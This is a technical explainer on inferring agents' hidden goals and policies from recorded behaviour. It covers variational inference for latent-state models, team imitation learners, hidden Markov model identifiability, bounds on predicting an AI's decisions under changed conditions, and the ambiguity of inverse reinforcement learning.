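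The observer can learn how goals change in the same way, by adding the probabilities of successive pairs of goals to prior counts for Tx. In the line world, it would add 0.42 to the count for switching from right to left. Seo and Unhelkar did this for each team member in their 2022 method, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL). In the simulated version of the box-carrying task, they gave BTIL 200 traces, 20 of them with labelled targets. Having to learn Tx, rather than being given it, left BTIL's policy for Alice about as close to the true one but doubled its error in inferring her target from new traces, from 0.15 to 0.30. A completely random policy combined with the true Tx had an error of 0.29, so in this task knowing how targets change was about as useful for inferring Alice's target as everything BTIL learned without being given Tx.

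### Why the alternation makes progress

It isn't obvious that two calculations, each relying on the other's guesses, should get anywhere. The argument that they do uses a quantity called the evidence lower bound, which Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe explain in *Variational Inference* (2016). Let q be any probability distribution over the unknowns, which are the latent states x and the policy π. Then

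log P(traces) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ P(x, π | traces))

L(q) = E[log P(traces, x, π)] − E[log q(x, π)]

where E is the average under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the true posterior. It is never negative, so L(q) can never exceed the log probability of the traces, which is why it is a lower bound. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q. Anything that raises L(q) must therefore bring q closer to the posterior.

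In the line world, for example, with the policy held fixed, the log probability of the trace is log 0.0558 ≈ −2.89. If q assigns probability 1 to the sequence right, right, right, the bound is −3.65. If q assigns probability 1/2 to that sequence and 1/2 to right, right, left, the bound rises to −3.02. If q uses the exact probabilities computed from the forward and backward messages, the bound equals the log probability.

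When the policy is also unknown, the exact posterior is intractable because the estimate of each row of the policy depends on every inferred goal. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution that factorises as q(x, π) = q(x) × q(π). It alternates between using a forward-backward pass to find the best q(x) for the current q(π) and using counts to find the best q(π) for the current q(x). Each step maximises the variational lower bound over one factor while the other is fixed, so the bound never falls. The older expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates in the same way but returns a single best policy instead of a distribution over policies.

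*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that a mean-field approximation can be inaccurate when the unknowns are strongly correlated. Methods for the AMM and FAMM reduce this inaccuracy by preserving the dependence between latent states within each sequence and treating only the latent states and the policy as independent of each other. If they also treated the goals at successive moves as independent, multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 5% chance that the line-world agent switched from left to right before its last move, instead of the correct 0.15%.

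Even the one cut has side effects. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior, so a fitted model tends to understate the uncertainty in its policy. The cut also changes the forward-backward pass, which must use a geometric average of the possible policies instead of the ordinary mean. Suppose one latent state has a single recorded leftward step in some cell and another has no data there. With three actions and prior counts of 1/3, the ordinary means make the next leftward step twice as probable under the first state, while the geometric averages make it about seven times as probable. States that already have data therefore attract more, which helps to remove unneeded states but can also lock in an early mistake.

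The main alternative is to sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is exact in the long run but slow. Blei and colleagues recommend it for small, expensive data sets when the researcher trusts the model and needs precise answers. Recordings of human teams are small and expensive, so sampling may deserve more use here than it gets. However, few people would claim to trust the model, so that condition is rarely met.

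### Learning how many latent states there are

So far the observer has known that there are two goals. Unhelkar and Shah combined the AMM with Bayesian nonparametric priors, which let the data influence the number of latent states. The usual prior of this kind for sequences is the hierarchical Dirichlet process. *Stochastic Variational Inference for Bayesian Time Series Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2014) develops variational methods for fitting hidden Markov models with this prior. These models have a latent state that changes over time but no actions.

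The prior starts from an unlimited list of possible states and divides a total weight of one among them, like breaking pieces off a stick. State 1 gets a random fraction, state 2 gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. If each break takes half on average, the expected weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The weights, multiplied by a constant, are the prior counts for every row of Tx. With a constant of 4, the first three states would start with 2, 1 and 0.5 imaginary transitions in each row. The process is hierarchical because all the rows share the same weights. Without the sharing, each latent state could have its own separate set of successors, and "wants the right end" might appear as a new state every time the agent reached it from a different state.

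No computer can store the whole list, so the fitting algorithm sets q to zero for every state beyond some number K, called the truncation. If each break takes half of the remaining weight, ten states cover 99.9% of the expected weight. K is an upper limit, and a fit may leave many of the K states unused. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Uncovering Rat Hippocampal Population Codes* (2014), which applies the method to recordings of rats' neurons, describes a version that keeps K separate weights and one extra weight for all remaining states. The main drawback of this version is that the shared weights can no longer be updated by simple counting, as the policy can. The algorithm can also start with a small K and add states as it runs, as in *Bayesian Nonparametric Dynamical Clustering of Time Series* (2025).

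When the number of states is learned, however, the states come without names. The FAMM and BTIL require the modeller to list the states in advance, which suits a task with five obvious targets better than one in which nobody knows how many moods or habits matter.

### What it costs

A forward-backward pass links every latent state at one step to every latent state at the step before, so its running time is proportional to N × K², where N is the number of recorded steps and K is the truncation, the maximum number of latent states. Doubling K therefore quadruples the time. For the worker with 27 combinations of urgency, fatigue and trust, each step takes 27² = 729 products in each direction.

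BTIL passes messages between a team's joint latent states. Seo and Unhelkar report that the computation this takes is proportional to h × |X|²ⁿ, where h is the length of a trace, |X| the number of latent states per member, and n the number of members. If each member's latent state is one of five targets, a team of two needs 625 products per step and a team of four needs 390,625.

An observer that has the trace can avoid the exponent by running a separate pass for each member, because the members influence each other's targets only through recorded actions. Seo and Unhelkar's 2025 method does this, which reduces the computation to n × h × |X|² products, or 100 per step for the four members. Separate passes would no longer give the right answer if the members could affect each other's thoughts through a channel missing from the trace, such as an unrecorded conversation.

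### What goes wrong, and how it shows

Alternation reaches a local maximum of the bound, which may not be the global one. The simplest failure comes from a perfectly even start. If the line-world observer begins with the same policy for both goals, each move has the same probability under both, so each observation is split in half between them and the two policies stay identical forever. Orlov-Savko and colleagues avoid this by drawing the starting policy at random.

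A policy table can also cause a less obvious fitting error, because each cell and goal has its own row. In a line of twenty cells, a bad starting point can lead latent state 1 to mean "wants the right end" in cells 1 to 10 and "wants the left end" in cells 11 to 20. Correcting this would require swapping the labels in ten cells at once. Changing one cell alone makes the fit worse, so the error can persist. The symptom is that agents seem to change their minds at the same place in trace after trace.

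The usual remedy for local peaks is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the run with the highest bound or the best forecasts. *Stochastic Variational Inference for Hidden Markov Models* (2014), whose method is only guaranteed to reach a local peak, uses 20 random restarts on a problem in genetics. If the runs disagree about what the latent states do, there is little reason to trust any of them. Agreement suggests that the optimiser is working, but several different models may still fit the data equally well.

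The runs will in any case number the states differently. The traces don't determine which goal is "state 1", so a model with K states has K! equally good labellings, or 120 for five states. When Seo and Unhelkar fitted their 2025 method to simulated workers without any labels, the second and third subtasks came out swapped. To score unlabelled models, Orlov-Savko and colleagues tried the possible matches between learned and true states and, for the AMM and FAMM, kept the one with the fewest errors on the test data. This is a fair way to compare algorithms in a simulation, but an observer of real people has no list of true states to match against.

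The labellings also complicate the choice of K. A mean-field fit usually covers only one labelling, so its bound is about log K! below the true log probability. This gap is 0.7 for two states and 4.8 for five, so comparing bounds unfairly penalises the larger model. Blei and colleagues say more generally that choosing models by the bound sometimes works but has no theoretical justification. It is safer to compare models by how well they predict held-out traces.

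If a model has too few latent states, one state has to cover several habits. With a single state for both goals, the line-world model would, like behavioural cloning, give every agent the same forecast of 45% right, 45% left and 10% waiting. Its errors would come in runs, because an agent that goes left once will probably do so again. If the model has too many states, it splits one goal into duplicates. Two states have nearly the same policy and the agent appears to keep switching between them, or a state accounts for only a handful of steps and disappears when the algorithm restarts.

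A good score can hide problems caused by sparse data. A row with no observations keeps its prior, whose mean gives every action the same probability. In their experiments, however, Orlov-Savko and colleagues sampled one policy from the final Dirichlet distribution instead of using the mean. With prior counts as small as 1/|A|, such a sample usually gives most of the probability in an unobserved row to one or two arbitrary actions, so the model looks confident about situations with no data. A second sample exposes the problem because it will favour different actions in those situations.

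The FAMM results also help to separate failures of fitting from missing information. Given 100 unlabelled walks in RoadWorld, the FAMM ranked the wrong action as most likely in 48% of the combinations of visible and latent state. Its error in inferring latent states from new walks was 0.31, where zero is perfect. With every walk labelled, the figures fell to 0% and 0.01. An observer with the right policy can therefore infer the pedestrian's preferences from a walk, and the hard part was learning that policy without labels.

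The rescue world with changing latent states gave the opposite pattern. The FAMM trained without labels identified the most likely action correctly in about 99% of combinations, but its error in inferring urgency and fatigue was still 0.32. Labelling every trace reduced this error only to 0.24. Fatigue in that world makes actions more random without changing which one is best, so a short stretch of behaviour contains little evidence of it, however well the observer has fitted the policy.

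### Replacing the tables with networks

Two systems from 2025 use neural networks instead of tables to model teammates in larger worlds.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a system that plays a harder version of the cooking game Overcooked with partners it has not played with before. TALENTS keeps the lower bound but changes how it finds q. An encoder network reads a recent stretch of a trace and directly outputs q, a distribution over a latent strategy z, and a decoder network predicts the partner's next actions from z. Training raises the bound for both networks together, so a new trace requires no alternation. The system then groups the strategies into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by measuring how much closer each strategy lies to its own cluster than to the others.

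During a game, TALENTS gives each cluster a weight. After each of the partner's actions, it adjusts the weights according to how well each cluster predicted that action, then redistributes a share α of the total weight evenly among the clusters. With a learning rate of one, this is the forward pass from the line world, and for two clusters α = 0.2 corresponds to a goal that persists with probability 0.9. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution remained fixed on the old partner's strategy and scored much worse in the second half.

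With unfamiliar artificial partners, TALENTS averaged 431 points, against 323 for an earlier system that also trains on generated partners. But in a kitchen with a rigid division of labour, it scored 28, against 70 for a simpler agent. In a study with 119 human participants, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either rival. However, Li and colleagues measured scores and people's impressions, which don't show whether a cluster corresponds to anything the partner had in mind.

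Seo and Unhelkar introduced the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL) in 2025 as the successor to BTIL. It is meant to recover each member's subtasks. Like the tabular methods, it alternates between two stages, but it carries out both differently. To infer the subtasks, it finds the single most probable sequence of them instead of computing probabilities at each step. In the line world, it would treat the last move as a step away from the right end and discard the 53% chance that the goal was on the left.

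To update the policy, DTIL doesn't count. It runs its current networks in a simulation of the task and compares what happens with the recorded traces. The comparison uses the occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of observation o, action a, subtask x and previous subtask x⁻ occurs, with earlier steps weighted more heavily:

ρ(o, a, x, x⁻) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(oₜ = o, aₜ = a, xₜ = x, xₜ₋₁ = x⁻)

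DTIL adjusts the policy πᵢ to match the frequencies of (o, a, x), and the rule ζᵢ for choosing subtasks to match those of (o, x, x⁻). It uses simulation because small errors compound, and a behavioural clone that drifts into a situation missing from the traces has not learned how to recover. Matching the frequencies penalises the drift itself, but it requires a simulator and, in these experiments, up to 200,000 steps of practice.

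Seo and Unhelkar prove that, if the teammates' behaviour is fixed, only one combination of πᵢ and ζᵢ produces a given occupancy measure. But that measure includes the subtasks, which the traces don't record. Seo and Unhelkar acknowledge that several models can reproduce the same demonstrations without subtask labels. They also prove that the mismatch shrinks with each round until it reaches a local optimum, provided the updates are small and some approximations hold.

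Tests of DTIL used 50 demonstrations per task, all by artificial teams. In a task with two agents and two conveyor belts, DTIL earned a reward of 16.8, against 24.1 for the agents it learned from and 14.7 for a similar method without subtasks. Labelling the subtasks in a fifth of the demonstrations raised DTIL's reward to 21.6. In two five-a-side combat games, it won 47% of its battles, while the original teams won 55% and 60%. The method without subtasks also won 47%, so modelling subtasks did not help the team win, possibly because the original teams in those games had no subtasks to discover.

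In a version of the box-carrying task where members see only their surroundings, there are about a million possible observations. BTIL could not perform this task and scored −150 in every trial, compared with −99 for the original team and −108 for DTIL without labels. Yet when both methods had labels for a fifth of the traces, BTIL identified the members' subtasks correctly about 90% of the time and DTIL 78%. Identifying subtasks in a recorded trace requires a table that is accurate for situations like the recorded ones. Performing the task also requires sensible actions in the situations that the player's own mistakes create, and BTIL's table had no entries for those.

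## Why different models can predict the same behaviour

A fitting algorithm can work perfectly and still return the wrong model, because another model may give every trace the same probability. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. When an agent's latent states are not identifiable, running the algorithm for longer or from more random starts doesn't help, though longer traces sometimes do. But some different agents produce identical traces no matter how long they are observed. Others behave alike only until conditions change.

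### Slips and changes of mind

Suppose an agent building a wall picks up a red or a blue brick at each step. Its goal is a red wall or a blue one, with equal probability at the start. Agent A never changes its goal but picks the wrong colour 20% of the time. Agent B always picks the colour of its current goal but changes its goal with probability 0.32 after each brick.

Both agents repeat their last colour 68% of the time. A repeats it when two picks in a row are both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. B repeats it whenever it keeps its goal, which has probability 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Since each colour is equally likely on the first pick, every pair of bricks has the same probability for both agents, so no number of two-brick traces would provide evidence about which agent left them.

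A third brick distinguishes A from B. A keeps the same goal throughout, so any two of its picks, including the first and third, match 68% of the time. B's first and third picks match only if it changed its goal twice or not at all, which has probability 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56.

| Colours of three bricks in a row | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Only the first differs | 0.16 | 0.22 |
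| Only the middle one differs | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Only the last differs | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A slip tends to leave one odd brick in the middle of a run, while a change of mind tends to start a new run. These differences are small in traces of three bricks, so an observer that starts with even odds needs about 135 such traces, on average, before the right agent is 100 times as probable as the wrong one. One longer trace can give nearly as much evidence. Five red bricks followed by five blue ones are about 70 times as probable under B as under A. Five red, one blue and four more red are about four times as probable under A as under B.

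Now suppose a robot fetches the bricks, and the agent has just picked up a blue one after five reds. If the agent is A, its goal is still a red wall with a probability above 99%, so the robot should keep fetching red bricks and might point out the mistake. If the agent is B, its goal is now a blue wall, so the robot should fetch a blue brick next. It shouldn't stock up on blue, though, because five bricks later B is almost as likely to want red. A robot that mistakes B for A will keep bringing the wrong colour and "correcting" choices that B meant to make. If it mistakes A for B, it will abandon the red wall every time A picks up the wrong brick.

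People who build a model can settle this question by accident when they choose which parts to specify in advance. Orlov-Savko and colleagues gave their RoadWorld model a Tx in which preferences never change, which was correct for their simulated pedestrian. If an observer makes the same assumption about B and fits only the policy to two-brick traces, the best-fitting policy has an error rate of 20%. The fitted model predicts those traces as well as any model could, but it wrongly represents B, which never slips, as careless.

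One trace of A is not enough, however long it is. A's goal stays the same from the first brick to the last, so a very long trace might show only that four in every five bricks are red. An agent that had no goal but preferred red bricks would leave the same trace. To tell the two apart, the observer has to watch A build several walls, some of them blue.

### A goal chosen by coin toss

Before each brick, Agent C tosses a coin to choose a goal colour, then always picks a brick of that colour. Agent D has no goal and tosses a coin to choose each brick. Any particular sequence of n bricks has probability 1/2ⁿ under both, so observing more bricks can't distinguish them. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) describes how, in general, a process can make a random choice earlier or later without changing the probability of any output. In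 this example, C makes the random choice when it picks a goal, and D makes it when it picks a brick.

Many other agents could produce these traces too. At each step, one might independently choose red as its goal with probability 0.25 and blue otherwise, then pick a red brick with probability 0.8 if its goal is red and 0.4 if its goal is blue. It picks red with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 at every step, so its traces are also indistinguishable from coin tosses. The traces determine only this overall probability, and infinitely many combinations of goals and policies produce it.

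C and D behave differently when somebody holds the goal fixed at red. C then picks red every time, while D has no goal to hold and keeps tossing its coin. C therefore always produces ten red bricks in a row, but D does so on average only once in 1,024 attempts. A single trace of ten bricks under this intervention can help distinguish C from D, which no number of ordinary traces could do.

A robot that only fetches bricks for C or D loses nothing by confusing them, because it can only guess the next colour in either case. The confusion matters to someone deciding whether to tell the agent which wall the customer ordered, because C could use that information if it were able to adopt the customer's choice as its goal, while D would have no use for it.

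Infrequent recording can make an agent with persistent goals look as if it chooses them at random. B keeps a goal for about three bricks on average. But if an observer logs only every fifth brick that B picks up, two successive entries match 50.3% of the time, about as often as if B chose each goal by coin toss.

Other ambiguities are harmless. Besides the renaming of states, Zubia and Jansen mention dummy states, such as a second latent state that also means "wants a red wall" and has the same policy as the first. Merging the two gives back the original model. Computer scientists call models that differ only in these ways bisimilar. Roughly, two models are bisimilar if their latent states can be sorted into shared groups, where states in the same group have the same action probabilities and the same chance of moving to each group, and each group has the same starting probability in both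 models. A version of C with renamed states or added dummy states is bisimilar to C, but D is not, because neither of C's latent states has D's fifty-fifty policy.

### When traces are enough

The four builders are hidden Markov models whose observations are the bricks, and mathematicians know a good deal about when such models are identifiable. The most useful result for small cases comes from Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*. If the number of latent states is known, the probabilities of three consecutive observations determine the whole model, up to renaming, under two conditions:

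- The matrix of transitions between latent states has full rank, so no row is a weighted sum of the others.
- The latent states' distributions over observations (here, their policies) are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

A and B meet both conditions. C fails the first because the next goal has the same probabilities whatever the current goal is. D, written with two latent states, fails the second because both states have the same policy.

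The proof shows why three observations can identify the model when two cannot. Given the latent state at the middle step, the three observations are independent of one another. The joint probabilities of two observations form a two-way table, which can usually be split into contributions from the latent states in many ways, as A and B illustrate, whereas those of three observations form a three-way table, which can be split in only one way if the conditions hold.

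An agent with more goals than actions cannot meet the second condition. If the builder sometimes wants a striped wall, it has three policies over two colours, and one of the three must be a weighted sum of the others. Longer runs can make up for this. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) explains that the policies then only need to be distinct, provided that the transition matrix has full rank and the latent state keeps returning to all its values. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1 as a sufficient run length when the number of latent states, K, is known. That is 36 observations for three goals and 188 for five.

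Much shorter runs are enough if we accept a weaker guarantee. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that 2K − 1 consecutive observations are enough for generic identifiability, so five observations are enough for three goals, and nine for five goals. Generic identifiability allows exceptions, but a random draw of the model's probabilities has no chance of producing one. For a model whose latent states have several components, like those of a FAMM, *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves generic identifiability under one condition, and strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, once a second condition holds.

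A result that holds only generically is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody draws agents at random. C is one of the exceptions. People who design models also often use exact zeros, ones and equalities, and exceptions tend to occur at those values.

These theorems do not include a separate variable for a visible state, such as the pedestrian's position. Economists have covered that case because they study people who choose repeatedly in changing circumstances. In an AMM, the visible state and action form one observed variable, which together with the latent state makes up a Markov chain. Higgins and Jochmans (2025) prove in *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables* that four consecutive observations can identify such a chain's transition probabilities and starting distribution, again up to renaming and under certain conditions. Hu and Shum had already shown in *Nonparametric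 identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* that four periods can suffice if the transition probabilities stay constant over time, and five if they change. An agent like C cannot meet any set of conditions that guarantees identification.

Learning an identifiable model may still take an impractical amount of data. Abraham and colleagues study a process with two latent states, which it leaves with probabilities p and q at each step. The quantity |1 − p − q| measures how strongly the current state affects the next one. It is 0.36 for B and zero for C. In the worst case, the data needed to learn the policies to a given accuracy grow as the inverse fourth power of this quantity. The quantity is 0.02 for an agent that changes its goal with probability 0.49 at each step and 0.2 for one that changes with probability 0.4, so learning the first agent's policies can take about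 10,000 times as much data.

Similar policies also make learning harder. Halving the difference between them multiplies the data needed to learn the policies by 16, and the data needed to learn how goals change by 64. This probably applies to a worker whose choices barely differ between two levels of fatigue. Other researchers had noticed that the EM algorithm performs poorly when the policies are similar. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of information in the data, which no algorithm could overcome.

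A computer can quickly check whether two fully specified models produce the same traces. Zubia and Jansen cite Azaria Paz's classical result that if models with n and n′ latent states differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 observations. For A and B the limit is three, so if the third brick had not separated them, no longer sequence would have. Two models of a worker, each with 27 latent states for the combinations of urgency, fatigue and trust, might agree on every run of 52 observations and differ only at the 53rd.

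Finding out whether a model has any rival is much harder, because it means checking every other setting of the model's probabilities. Zubia and Jansen prove that this can be as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations has no solution in real numbers, a problem with no known fast method. They also point out that most published conditions for identifiability are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be identifiable. In practice, an observer with a large model therefore often won't know whether its traces could have identified that model.

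### A condition nobody has recorded

All these theorems concern behaviour under the conditions in which the observer collected its traces. The medical AI of Bellot and colleagues is a numerical example of how an observer can know all of that behaviour and still not know what the agent will do under other conditions.

The AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and the patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. The next table gives each type's result under each treatment, with treatment 0 first. The AI's two possible internal models both imply the results in the third column, so they agree on all the data. The last two columns show what each model implies for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

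| Type | Usual blood pressure | Result at usual pressure, both models | Result at level 1, first model | Result at level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
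| Share of successes | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

For ordinary patients, both models give expected success rates of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, so the AI prefers treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, the first model gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI still prefers treatment 1. The second model gives 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI switches to treatment 0.

The disagreement comes entirely from patients of types 2, 3 and 5. Patients of types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1 anyway, so the existing data show how the treatments affect them at that level. Nobody has observed the other three types at level 1, and each model contains a different assumption about how the treatments would affect them there. More records of ordinary patients would only confirm the figures that are the same in both models.

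The awning model of the pedestrian failed for the same reason, since no recorded morning had separated the awnings from the bus.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues then ask what an observer can still predict after a change of this kind. They assume optimality, meaning that the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model. They also assume grounding, meaning that in a given setting, the agent's internal model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision. The medical AI is grounded among ordinary patients because it has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure.

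The observer knows what change is coming and has data on the effects of every decision, including those the agent normally avoids. It can get this data if the agent explored before settling on a policy.

Let z be the value that the change imposes, here blood pressure at level 1. Write P_d(z) for the recorded probability of z under decision d, and P_d(z, success) for the recorded probability that z and success occur together. In the worst case for d, every patient who doesn't naturally have z would fail to recover once the change imposes it. In the best case, all of them would recover. The agent's expected success rate for d after the change must therefore lie between

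P_d(z, success) and P_d(z, success) + 1 − P_d(z)

The observer can rule out a decision if its best case is worse than another's worst case. For the medical AI, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The full theorem covers any utility Y between 0 and 1, and it also lets the agent see a context c, such as a patient's age, before deciding. For each decision d, let k_d be the recorded share of patients who have both c and z, u_d the average utility among them, and m_d the share of all patients who don't have z. The observer can rule out d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

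u_d × k_d / (k_d + m_d) > (u_d′ × k_d′ + m_d′) / (k_d′ + m_d′)

Without a context, both denominators equal one and the formula reduces to comparing worst and best cases. The "only if" half means that whenever the inequality fails for every alternative d, there are two internal models that fit all the data, one that makes d′ the best choice and one that doesn't. No method of analysis could then rule out d′ without further information.

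Suppose instead that 90% of ordinary patients already have blood pressure at level 1. Of all patients, 70% are at that level and recover under treatment 1, while 20% are at that level and recover under treatment 0. For patients on the second drug, the recovery rate is then at least 0.7 under treatment 1 and at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 under treatment 0. The observer therefore knows that the AI will not choose treatment 0 for these patients, even without knowing which model the AI has.

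The formula also implies that, if the treatments don't affect blood pressure and there is no context, one treatment's worst case can exceed the other's best case only if more than half of ordinary patients already have the imposed value. In the original example only 40% do, so no pattern of recoveries could have ruled out a treatment.

Even when an observer can't rule out any decision, data can still narrow the range of possible preferences. In the example, the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. When there are many possible decisions, a safety case may only need to rule out a single dangerous one. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision and strongly predictable if it can exclude all but one. They also prove that the ranges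 narrow if the agent is grounded in several settings, including some where experimenters have already imposed part of the change.

The ranges widen when the observer knows less about the change. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1. If the observer knows that figure but not its cause, the guaranteed minimum for the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55, and the minimum for treatment 0 falls from −0.8 to −1. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any next decision.

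Even when the setting stays the same, an observer cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, one measure of whether an AI intends to be fair is how much better or worse it thinks a person would have fared as a member of another group. Whatever the AI has done so far, its behaviour is consistent with a range of answers that has width one and includes zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair by this measure, or that it is close to being fair.

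Optimality and grounding are strong assumptions, and people often violate both. Agent A is not optimal because it fails to act on its goal one time in five, and a pedestrian who is wrong about her bus stop is not grounded. Bellot and colleagues show that the approach still works when the assumptions are relaxed somewhat. If an agent notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when the utility gap is at least that large. If the AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the two minimum advantages become −0.55 and −0.88.

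The observer may also be wrong about what the agent wants. If the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows recovery, the minimum advantages are −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. If there is no known connection between the AI's notion and the recorded measure, both minimums fall to −1, and the observer can predict nothing about the new patients without some way of learning what the AI is trying to achieve.

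## Inferring goals when the agent may not be rational

An observer that doesn't know what an agent wants has to infer it from the agent's choices, usually by inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number given for each state and action, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), computer scientists took up this problem in 2000, while economists had been working on nearly the same one since the 1980s. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by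 16% to 24%.

Unlike a policy table, a reward carries over to new situations. But to infer the pedestrian's reward from her steps, the car needs an assumption about how she chooses actions based on what she wants.

### The noisy-rational rule

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest Q, the total reward it can expect after that action. People don't, so most methods assume the noisy-rational or Boltzmann rule:

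π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every available action b, and β is the rationality constant. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best action as β grows. The simulated rescue worker of Orlov-Savko and colleagues follows this rule, with β equal to one divided by her fatigue.

Suppose the pedestrian reaches a fork and expects a reward of 1 from the right-hand path and 0 from the left-hand one. She turns right with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73 if β = 1, 0.88 if β = 2, and 0.99 if β = 5. The car infers the difference in expected reward from how often she turns right, using the fact that the logarithm of the odds equals β times that difference. If she turns right 73% of the time, the car infers a difference of 1 if it assumes β = 1, but 0.5 if it assumes β = 2.

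Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. Their agent always takes its best option, but its rewards include small, changing parts that the observer can't see. For example, a friend waving from across the road might make crossing more rewarding. The formula follows if these parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Rawat and Rust show that the two derivations also agree for sequential decisions. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether she is careless or has reasons the car can't observe.

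### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose the car knows β, knows where every path leads and has watched long enough to know her policy exactly. It still can't determine her reward. Three candidates, with β = 1:

- She gets 1 for boarding the bus at the end of the right-hand path, and nothing for turning either way.
- She gets 1 for turning right, and nothing for boarding the bus.
- She gets −0.31 for turning right and −1.31 for turning left, and nothing for boarding the bus.

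Each reward scores the right-hand path 1 higher than the other, so under each she turns right 73% of the time. The numbers in the third reward are the logarithms of her choice probabilities. As Rawat and Rust point out, a reward of this kind fits any policy perfectly, but it only restates her habits as if they were goals.

The general rule is that an observer can replace a reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

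without changing the policy. Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, E is the average over the next state s′, and h is any function of the state. The new reward pays the agent h for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the additions cancel along every route. (The first candidate becomes the second if γ = 1 and h is 1 at the bus and 0 elsewhere.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour fixes the reward only up to such a function. In a world with 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy has only 300 free probabilities. The missing 100 are the values of h.

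If roadworks swap the two paths, a pedestrian who values the bus now tends to turn left, while one who values turning right still tends to turn right. Watching her in both layouts would therefore help distinguish the candidate rewards, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant. A simpler and more common solution is to assume that one action in each state has a known reward, for example that waiting is worth nothing. This makes the inferred reward unique, but if the assumption is false, that reward is wrong even though it still fits the data perfectly. Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits, so the ambiguity doesn't affect them.

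### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the car has a correct model of how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward R and a planner p, a function that maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

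Any reward at all can fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. If the pedestrian always turns right at the fork, the car could explain this in at least three ways:

- Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she minimises it perfectly.
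- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Each sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits her behavior equally well. If planner p and reward R produce her policy, so does the reward −R with a planner that flips the sign of its input and then applies p. For example, "she wants to catch the bus and is fairly good at it" predicts the same steps as "she wants to miss the bus and is very bad at it". A car that used the second explanation to help her would block her way.

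Swapping the paths doesn't distinguish these two, because the flipped pair makes the same prediction in every layout. This makes the ambiguity worse than the one about h. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits all her behaviour makes the machine's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

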